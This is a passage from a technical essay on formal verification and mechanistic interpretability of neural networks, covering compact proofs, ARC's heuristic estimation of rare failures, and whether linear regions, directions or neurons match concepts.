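Some of the first-layer results also raise doubts. An attack can never succeed where a valid certificate exists, so the share of certified cases cannot be higher than the share that survived attack. Yet for the condition that the chosen words keep enough weight, Zhang and colleagues report 95.4% certified and 89.0% surviving at a radius of 0.001, and 85.4% and 44.8% at 0.005. They explain that the attack found perturbations that broke the condition in cases their method had certified, which would mean that those certificates are false. Their certified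 range for entropy is also narrower, on average, than the range that attacks produced. Perhaps the two sets of figures measure slightly different things, but as reported they cannot both be right. The results for the most-attended word in the same layer do not have this problem, with 70.2% certified and 72.7% surviving.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether certificates can help decide which attention head to remove from a model. They trained a model with 1,218 parameters and two heads per layer to detect a repeated token, and found that it could lose either head without losing accuracy. Engineers often make this choice by looking at gradients, which here favoured keeping head 1. Head 1 also had the steadier attention. At a radius of 0.02, its most-attended token was certifiably stable in 97% of cases, against 72% for head 0. Zhang and colleagues still removed head 1, reasoning that a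 head that tracks repeated tokens should shift its attention when the input changes. Over 20 training runs, removing the head with steadier attention gave an average accuracy of 84.5% under attack, compared with 78.5% for the gradient rule, although the two rules gave different results in only eight runs.

The researchers had treated stable attention in GPT-2 as a sign that a head reliably performs its published role, but in this small model they treated it as a sign that the head was doing nothing useful. The certificate measured how stable each head's attention was, and the researchers needed to understand the task before they could tell whether stability was good.

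## The view that understanding should shorten proofs or replace them

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN has to rule out every combination of neuron states that its bounds leave open, so most of its proofs cover only small balls. Someone who understood how the network does its task might be able to skip much of this work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a network small enough to understand almost completely. They worked out its algorithm with the usual interpretability methods, then used it to write short proofs about the network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

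### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, but it has only one attention head, no ReLUs and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. On average, the copies were correct on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) possible inputs.

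Each theorem gives a lower bound b on a particular network's accuracy. The proof strategy combines a program that computes b from the weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy. The researchers write the argument once and only have to run the program again for each new network. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

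Because the argument holds for any weights, a mistaken explanation can't produce a false theorem. It only lowers the bound b, so the bound is also a test of the explanation.

The simplest useful strategy is brute force, which runs the network on every input. To do better, Gross and colleagues used what they had learned about the attention head. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, largely ignores the order of the numbers, and copies whatever it attends to. The final scores are therefore mostly a weighted average of copied numbers, plus a small direct contribution from the last number in the sequence.

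This structure allows a shorter proof. For example, in the input (20, 7, 50, 31), the largest number is 50 and the last is 31. If the network is correct on every sequence that ends in 31 and is made up of 50, 31 and at most one of 20 and 7, it is also correct on the original input. The program only needs to check sequences with up to three distinct numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64³) instead of its fourth power.

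Even shorter proofs avoid going through triples of numbers. They bound parts of the network separately, which can combine extremes that never occur together, as interval arithmetic did in the earlier example network. Suppose one part contributes 0 in case A and 10 in case B, while another contributes between 9 and 11 in case A and between −1 and 1 in case B. The total is always at least 9, but adding the parts' separate minimums gives a bound of −1. Gross and colleagues improve the bound with what they call the "mean+diff trick", which moves the second part's average for each case, 10 or 0, into the first part. The first part then equals 10 in both cases and what remains of the second is at least −1, so the bound is 9.

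They tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter kind. Some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

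The cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The next step reduces compute by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 more points.

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting the numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the structure the proof relies on. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 output scores on every input. The cubic proof leaves 2¹⁴ and the shorter ones 2¹² or 2¹³. By this measure, shorter proofs used more understanding, though the researchers call the correlation only suggestive. They had few other ways to shorten a proof, so some correlation was likely. Comparing networks under the same proof strategy gives better evidence. Some strategies replace the attention scores with a simple approximation based only on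 the size of each number in the input, and these tended to prove higher accuracy for networks that fit the approximation more closely.

The researchers acknowledge that they learned little new about the network from the exercise. It did show which parts of the network they had not understood, because they could not shorten the proof for those parts.

### Why small errors ruin short proofs

The matrix that determines the attention scores is a product of several smaller matrices. Each is a simple pattern plus a small remainder with no identified structure. If the program multiplies the matrices before approximating the result, the error is small. Approximating each matrix separately takes less computation, but then the proof has to allow for the remainders combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy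 bound useless.

Random errors mostly cancel. If 10,000 errors of +1 or −1 are independent, their total is typically around 100, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 10,000. The difficulty is likely to grow with depth, since each layer adds its own errors and passes on those it receives. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small, in which case there may be no short proof.

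### Many linear pieces as one integral

This network had no ReLUs, so it had no activation patterns. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the approach to a transformer with a layer of 512 ReLUs. The transformer adds two numbers modulo 59, so the count returns to 0 after 58. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles and add them by turning around a circle. They had described what the ReLU layer computes by running it on every input, but had not explained how the layer computes it.

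Yip and colleagues found that most neurons work mainly with a single frequency k. When the network adds a and b, neuron i receives a sum roughly proportional to cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ), where φᵢ is an angle specific to that neuron. Its contribution to the score of each possible answer c is weighted by roughly cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The angles φᵢ are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates the area under a curve, with one rectangle per neuron:

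∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

The formula also explains the activation patterns. A neuron is on when its first cosine is positive, so for any input the neurons that are on occupy about half of the circle. As a + b changes, this half-circle turns, and neurons switch off at one end and on at the other. Every switch produces a new pattern and a new linear piece. One angle predicts the pattern and one integral approximates the result on every piece, whereas a region-by-region description would have to list all the patterns and pieces.

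Long lists of pieces are unavoidable for some tasks. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that, for a fixed modulus, a network with one ReLU layer needs more neurons to add more numbers exactly, because each ReLU can bend the output at most once along a line of inputs. If regions are to support explanations of larger networks, researchers will probably have to describe many regions at once, which requires some regularity in the weights, such as the even spacing of the angles.

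Yip and colleagues used the integral to bound the error for all inputs at once. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the error of each rectangle depends only on its width and position, and the computation takes time proportional to the number of neurons. For the network they studied most closely, the proved bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but the researchers had no efficient way to prove by how much.

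These bounds cover the approximation of the integral and small mismatches in the angles, but not the weaker second frequency, usually double the first, that most neurons also carry. They therefore do not prove that the network adds correctly. Yip and colleagues found that the second frequency helps the network on inputs where the main mechanism gives a weak signal, so the integral alone is an incomplete explanation. The regularity also varies between networks. Of 151 networks they trained on the same task, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and only 54 of those had angles that passed their test for even spacing.

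### The case for giving up on proof

Both studies needed a nearly complete account of a tiny network. Some researchers no longer expect to get such an account of large models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate practical problems.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, kept the ambition to explain networks fully but gave up on proof. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term. A proof must account for every way in which parts of a network could interact, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. It therefore has to show that the remainders contain no harmful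 structure, and the absence of structure is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect anything else.

ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation lists the structure found so far, treats everything else as random, and gives a best guess. For the digits of π, the guess is that each digit appears one tenth of the time. The guess can be revised if someone finds more structure. ARC produced such an explanation for the network that finds the largest number, following the cubic proof but estimating the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

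If explanations no longer have to be proofs, researchers need another way to tell good ones from bad. ARC suggests surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising a behaviour remains given an explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total surprise is that of the explanation itself, meaning how many features of the network it points out that could have been different, plus that of the behaviour given the explanation.

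ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits. Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. That observation costs one bit, and each of the 256 outputs now carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Further observations compare the circuit's two halves:

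| Structure pointed out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last line is a complete explanation. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and "A or not A" is always true. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC does not require every explanation to be one. The two parts of the total correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound. Both are in bits, so we can add them and compare explanations by their totals. The example is favourable because its designer built the pattern into the circuit.

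### Estimating behaviour without running the network

By 2025, ARC had adopted a more concrete test. An explanation passes if it lets someone estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well as they could by running the network on random inputs. The comparison matters most for rare failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a failure is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain none, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

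The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case where structure reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸.

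ARC conjectures that this is possible in general. According to its matching sampling principle, every network has a short explanation from which some "mechanistic" method can estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does in the same time. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a working rule that the method must never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The explanations are written for algorithms and may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so ARC gives up human readability as well as proof.

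The main result so far, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), is for ReLU networks with random weights. The method follows the distribution of the neurons' values from layer to layer. In the example network, let x₁ and x₂ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum entering v₁₁ is then normal with variance 2, which gives v₁₁ a mean of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682. The same holds for v₁₂, and the two are independent. The sum entering v₂₁, which is 0.5v₁₁ − 0.2v₁₂, therefore has mean 0.169 and variance 0.198. If we treat this sum as normal too, v₂₁ has mean 0.275.

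The true mean is 0.237. The estimate is 16% too high because the sum is not normally distributed. For a quarter of all inputs, both first-layer neurons are off and the sum is exactly 0. In a wide network, each sum combines hundreds of terms and is much closer to normal. Wu and colleagues correct for the remaining deviations with further statistics called cumulants.

They tested the method, which does not identify any linear regions, on networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of arithmetic, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs, it had a typical error below 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000.

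Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, estimate how much of a space lies in the intersection of randomly chosen half-spaces. In a network without biases, the region of inputs that share a first-layer activation pattern is an intersection of half-spaces. For random weights, the method could therefore estimate a pattern's coverage, the share of inputs to which a guarantee based on that pattern would apply.

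Neither method yet works on trained networks, the ones that matter for safety. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that training can make particular high-order statistics important, and the current method would drop them. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, recording structure as it forms, and then train the model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the organisation, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

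### When an estimate is wrong

Researchers in verification can object that a heuristic estimate may be wrong without warning. A sound verifier that cannot prove a claim returns "unknown", while an estimator returns a number whether or not it has missed something important. In ARC's example, if the three conditions always occur together, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The calculation for v₂₁ gave no sign of its 16% error either.

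This problem is most serious for rare failures, because there are no observed cases to compare with the estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can hide real failures and proposes a scoring method that still works for estimators whose output collapses to zero. An auditor given an estimate of zero may be unable to tell whether the model is safe or the method has failed.

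ARC has a partial answer. Wu and colleagues proved theorems about their method's average error over random weights (for polynomial activation functions, though they expect the results to extend to ReLU). A solution for trained networks would need a similar guarantee over the randomness of training. Such guarantees cover how often the method goes wrong, but not whether it has gone wrong on the network at hand. ARC also does not require explanations to be checkable. It proposes a version that does, but that version allows a running time longer by a factor of the network's size, and ARC doubts it will be feasible. This weakness is more dangerous when a developer trains a model to lower the estimate, because training could favour failures that the estimator misses. ARC aims for estimators that are robust to such pressure, but has not built one for trained networks.

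A proven bound can be too loose to use. If every verifier returns "unknown" for a network, a fallible estimate may still be better than nothing, for example in deciding which behaviours to test first. But such an estimate is a poor substitute for proof when someone is actively searching for failures.

### Proofs written by AI

Gross and colleagues devised their proof strategies themselves. AI systems could greatly reduce the effort this takes. In a related example, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that ARC had been working on for about six months.

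The conjecture was a stronger form of the matching sampling principle. With N samples, the squared error of sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always keeps the corresponding sum finite, which would mean beating sampling by a small but definite margin. The model found a counterexample, which the researchers confirmed in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The counterexample does not refute the weaker, original principle. Hilton and colleagues now think it was a mistake to spend about a person-year on a formal problem that AI systems would probably soon be able to solve.

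This proof is about estimators in general, not the weights of a particular network, but compact proofs also depend on formal mathematical arguments. An AI system could propose thousands of strategies, and a proof checker could reject the invalid ones, so nobody would have to trust the system that wrote them. We could then use the bound to judge how good each strategy was. Easier search may find structure in the remainders that people have missed, but some remainders may have no structure to find, so some bounds may stay loose however long AI systems search.

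Heuristic explanations are harder to automate in this way, because no program can check whether a method is "mechanistic". ARC had hoped that the stronger conjecture would provide a formal test, since AI systems work much better with formal goals. The counterexample rules out the simplest version of that test. Some ordinary sampling schemes that spread their points evenly would also have passed that version without explaining anything about the network.

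## Whether linear regions match meaningful concepts

A proof about a linear region, or about a partial pattern that covers many regions, explains something only if people can say what the inputs it covers have in common. The proved pattern for the digit 1 fixed hundreds of neurons, and people could describe it only by pointing to the images that follow it. Whether regions match concepts in general has to be tested by experiment. Black and colleagues did this in 2022 with an image classifier and a language model, and later work on directions and single neurons offers competing answers.

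### Neurons, directions and groups of regions

The simplest unit of explanation is the single neuron. Neuroscientists studied brains this way for about a century and found, for example, cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving patches. Many artificial neurons also respond to one recognisable thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron in a mid-sized version of GPT-2 responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

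Many researchers therefore interpret directions instead of individual neurons. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. On this view, each feature has its own direction, and the length along it shows how strongly the feature is present. If a layer has more features than neurons, which is called superposition, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so one feature partly activates others. ReLUs can suppress this interference. Suppose one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later ReLU neuron that switches on only when both are active will respond mainly to car wheels.

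But the same ReLUs make it harder to interpret directions as concepts. When Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. If a vector's length measured only the strength of a concept, multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same positive number should not change which concepts the activations represent.

The small example network cannot show this effect, because it has no biases and scaling an input never changes its pattern. Suppose we give v₁₂ a bias of −5, so that v₁₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 5):

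- The input (4, 3) gives v₁₁ = 1 and v₁₂ = 2, then v₂₁ = 0.1 and v₂₂ = 0, so the class is 1.
- The input (12, 9) gives v₁₁ = 3 and v₁₂ = 16, then v₂₁ = 0 and v₂₂ = 0.1, so the class is 2.

Both inputs lie in the same direction from the origin, but between them v₂₁ switches off and v₂₂ switches on. A direction therefore has the same effect only within some range. Black and colleagues proposed that the boundaries of linear regions determine that range.

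A single region is too small to match a concept, so the proposed unit is a group of nearby regions. Nearness is measured by Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose states differ between two patterns. Neighbouring regions usually differ in one neuron, so their affine functions should be similar unless that neuron's weights are unusually large. This is only a rule of thumb. In the original example network, crossing the line x₂ = 3x₁/7 switches off one neuron and changes the margin from 0.6x₁ − 1.4x₂ to 0, although one switch normally matters less in a network with thousands of neurons.

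### Clusters of activation patterns

Black and colleagues made three predictions. The first was that when a direction has several meanings, each meaning belongs to a separate group of regions. To look for such groups, they used an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points, and first applied it to the activations themselves in InceptionV1 and GPT-2. Most clusters appeared to have one meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA code or a particular emotional state.

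They then clustered GPT-2's activation patterns, using only which neurons were on, and again found clusters with recognisable meanings. Clusters in early layers grouped variants such as "http" and "https", while some in later layers grouped different phrases for the patients in a medical trial. Although the patterns leave out the sizes of the activations, a long pattern places so many constraints on them that it preserves much of that information.

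The clusters are weaker evidence than they seem that linear regions match concepts. Black and colleagues expected small neighbourhoods to have one meaning because networks treat similar activations similarly, but this would be true wherever the region boundaries lay. They also judged the meanings by reading examples. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A useful control would be to cluster the patterns of an untrained GPT-2 and have people label the results without knowing which model they came from.

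Another result in the same experiment favours directions. Black and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of a limited number of shared components, to layer 4 of GPT-2 small. This produced 64 directions, and the pattern clusters closest to each direction mostly had related meanings. They also found single-meaning directions in InceptionV1. Some directions must therefore keep their meaning across many regions. But they compared only the examples most closely aligned with each direction, so the result reveals little about what a direction means when it is a minor part of an activation.

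### Boundaries between classes

The second prediction was that more region boundaries lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Activations for images of different classes are usually further apart, and a longer line crosses more boundaries regardless of class. Black and colleagues therefore measured the density of boundaries, dividing the Hamming distance between two patterns by the ordinary distance between the activations.

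In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower within classes than between them. The difference was nearly fifteen times its standard error (t = −14.7), so chance is not a plausible explanation. It was absent in an untrained network and grew in layers closer to the output. This is the best controlled of the three experiments. But the difference was small despite the large t-statistic, and a slightly higher average density between classes does not show where any particular concept begins or ends.

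Black and colleagues' third prediction was that, as an activation is scaled, the predicted class would change where the activation crosses many boundaries. They scaled activations in one layer of InceptionV1 up and down and found a peak in boundary density about halfway between the original activation and the origin. The same peak appeared in random directions, but not in untrained networks. When they scaled activations up, the boundaries became sparser, yet the predicted class still changed often. They concluded that boundaries mark at most the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

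This failure is unsurprising given the geometry. In the modified example, the line from the origin through (4, 3) crosses its last boundary at 2.5 times that input and stays in one region after that. Within that region, each class score is a single affine function of the scale, so in general one score can overtake another, changing the predicted class, without any neuron changing state.

### Concepts larger than regions

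In language models, the areas with a stable meaning seem to be much larger than linear regions. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues studied such areas in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). The residual stream is the list of numbers that a model keeps for each word and that every layer adds to. The researchers took two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". They moved in small steps from one prompt's activation after the first layer to the other's and recorded how the model's output changed.

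For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed gradually. Janiak and colleagues interpret the stretches with little change as stable regions. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models had none. Other model families, except Gemma, gave similar results.

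While the output made a single jump, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates (the units that control how much of a signal passes) changed sign. This count underestimates the boundaries crossed, since it covers one layer and compares only the two ends of the path. So a single stable region probably contains very many linear regions, and most on/off boundaries inside it make little difference to the output. Janiak and colleagues did not measure the size of stable regions directly. They also identified the regions by the model's output, so activations in one region lead to similar predictions partly by definition.

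A readable explanation therefore has to merge linear regions. *REALM* (2026) does this for ReLU networks by clustering the activation patterns into a few regimes and fitting a simple model to each. Each regime is a union of linear regions on which the network is approximately affine. The explanation is shorter but no longer exact, so a guarantee would need a bound on the difference between the simple model and the network, as with replacement models.

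The best current evidence for grouping nearby patterns comes from image classifiers. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 540 networks with ReLU or one of three smooth activation functions. For each test image, they recorded only the signs of the last hidden layer's outputs. They then took a majority vote among the labels of the training images whose sign patterns were closest to the test image's in Hamming distance. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, this vote was about as accurate as the network itself.

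They also changed the signs and sizes of the activations separately. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about chance. When they kept all the original signs but replaced every size with a random number, a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, still classified 93% to 95% of images correctly. Plain feedforward networks with ReLU, GELU or SiLU lost 32 to 36 percentage points of accuracy.

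The comparison is uneven because errors spread to later layers in the first test, while in the second the researchers restored the correct signs at every layer. A flipped ReLU also outputs a negative number, which a normal ReLU never does. Göring and colleagues found separate evidence that patterns matter. When they trained networks with a penalty that pushed apart the patterns of images in the same class, accuracy stayed high on the training images but fell sharply on new ones.

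A vote among the nearest patterns is close to what Black and colleagues meant by a group of nearby regions. It would also suit a verifier, because the mixed-integer encoding already has an on/off variable for each undecided neuron, so "at most ten neurons differ from this pattern" is a single linear inequality. Göring and colleagues did not try proofs of this kind with a verifier, and the verifier's bounds might be too loose. Their groups were also measured in the last hidden layer and correspond to the classes the network was trained to output, which does not show that regions in earlier layers correspond to concepts such as fur or wheels.

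### Features that occur together

If images can contain any combination of 20 independent features, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A clustering that puts each image in one group might need a group for each combination. An explanation in terms of directions would need only 20 directions, because several can be present at once. Black and colleagues recognised this problem. Their clusters act like features of which only one can be active at a time, and the researchers did not know how to break regions down into features that people could understand independently. They were also unsure whether the benefits of their approach outweighed its drawbacks.

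They suggested combining directions with regions, for example by looking for features in the patterns instead of only clustering them. They also proposed describing how a network moves distant but similar inputs, such as two very different pictures of cats, into nearby regions of a later layer. Both ideas would keep directions in the explanation and use regions to specify where each direction is valid.

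Independent evidence also suggests that directions can match meaningful concepts. In 2023, Anthropic researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions, for things such as legal language and Hebrew text, and a blinded rater found the directions much easier to interpret than the neurons. Researchers can also test a direction by adding it to a model's activations and observing the output. *J-space, open models*, an informal set of follow-up experiments by Elie, reports that Anthropic showed in 2026 that the middle layers of its models contain directions that steer the output in this way.

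This evidence shows that directions are useful, but not that they have the same effect at every strength or in every context, which a proof would require. A verifier can express "this direction exceeds a threshold" as a single linear inequality on a layer's activations, which is much simpler than a list of neuron states. Whether that inequality implies anything about the output depends on the neurons in later layers, so the proof would still have to account for the linear regions.

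### New evidence for single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models can have large positive or negative outputs, and Cammarata treats the two signs, called poles, separately. In preliminary checks, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

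These numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata argues that many apparent mixtures result from growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These meanings are related by how the neuron developed, though they look arbitrary in a list of examples.

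Cammarata also re-examined InceptionV1, which had supplied much of the original evidence for polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were easy to interpret after changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. This weakens one motive for the polytope lens, since Black and colleagues took an example of a polysemantic neuron from a late layer of the same model. It does not affect their argument about scaling, which does not depend on polysemantic neurons.

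In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the same contribution, supporting the word "John", in two texts that have little in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the Gospel writer John.

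Linear regions depend on whether each neuron is above or below zero, but this may not be the most meaningful boundary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each word through a few of its many expert subnetworks. For each word, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its activation values. Whether a neuron is slightly above or slightly below zero hardly affects the model, even though the two values fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

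This seems to conflict with Göring and colleagues' finding that signs matter more than sizes, but they flipped signs at random, including those of strong activations, whereas Tigges and colleagues removed only weak activations. The models were also very different. A small image classifier may spread its evidence over many neurons of similar importance, so that their signs together give the answer, while a language model may depend on fewer, much stronger activations for each word.

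Directions and neurons may each be the right unit for describing different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the residual stream stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), but that the MLP neurons that read from and write to it do not. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream needs more compression and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this account, researchers would describe stored information with directions and computation with neurons.

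### Short partial patterns as a compromise

If single neurons have clear meanings, a condition on a few of them should be easier to understand than a full activation pattern. This is an inference from the neuron findings, since none of these researchers was looking for preconditions for a verifier. The condition should also check whether activations exceed a threshold above zero, because strong activations have the clearest meanings. Prophecy's 2025 version already accepts such rules.

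In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a level between single neurons and full activation patterns in sparse autoencoders. They treat a concept as a set of examples, and describe it by requiring a chosen group of neurons to be active while the others may be active or inactive. They use a group because the inputs that activate one neuron can form too broad a set, and the inputs that share a full pattern can form one that is too narrow. In a ReLU autoencoder, the activations that meet such a condition form a convex set.

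Convexity limits what these conditions can express. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of examples, a group of neurons can separate a concept exactly only if the convex hull of the concept's examples (the smallest convex set containing them) contains no other examples. In the original example network, no convex set of inputs can contain the ties at (−1, 0) and (2, 1) but exclude their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which belongs to class 2. The first layer maps these three points to (0, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 1), where the third is no longer between the other two. A short pattern on the second layer can separate the two ties from the class 2 point. Deeper layers may therefore be better places to look for concepts.

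Combining neurons often improved the match. The tests covered 15 concepts, made up of ten classes of photographs and five ratings of restaurant and business reviews. For 13 of them, the best match used more than one ReLU neuron. The F1 score falls when a condition misses examples or includes wrong ones. For tench, a kind of fish, it rose from 0.446 with one neuron to 0.768 with five, but for one-star reviews it rose only from 0.541 with one neuron to 0.590 with three. Even a condition with the higher of these scores would define a concept poorly. When both types of autoencoder tested were compared, the best match for 12 of the 15 concepts was a single neuron in the type that keeps only the strongest activations.

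A label can also score well and still be wrong. Researchers searched 36 autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B for neurons that match the first letter of a word or word fragment. They found a close match for only 5% of autoencoder-letter pairs. The neuron for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to detect the letter near the start of a word. A rule describing this neuron had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out examples but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. These neurons are features of a replacement model, and such features can also change when the text is paraphrased, so neurons in the language model itself might give better results.

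A pattern may be too weak for a proof even if its meaning can be stated exactly. In the example network, "v₁₁ is on" has an exact meaning but does not guarantee a class unless v₁₂ is also off. Adding neurons to a pattern makes proofs easier, but it usually makes the pattern's meaning harder to describe.

The number of neurons needed to explain a language model depends on what is being explained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe circuits as sparsely as autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control one behaviour. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each word to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but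 their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Short patterns therefore look more promising for narrow claims about one behaviour than for a full account of what the model does with a word.

Neurons may also be better for describing outputs than for selecting inputs. The "John" neuron has a clear effect, but a precondition based on it would group texts about password cracking with texts about the Bible. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found a similar difference in safety tasks, where neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron's direct contribution follows from its weights, so we can calculate the smallest possible contribution above any activation threshold without a verifier. Later layers could still cancel that contribution,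 and ruling this out would require a proof about the rest of the model.

Names for neurons come from tests on particular texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the neuron findings would hold for nonsense, prompts designed to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This matters more for proofs than for ordinary explanations, because a proof covers every input that satisfies its precondition, however unusual. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes instead. A proof about all inputs that activate this neuron would also cover the tornado texts, so it would be a mistake to read it as a proof about Colorado.

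## Whether the method can reach large networks

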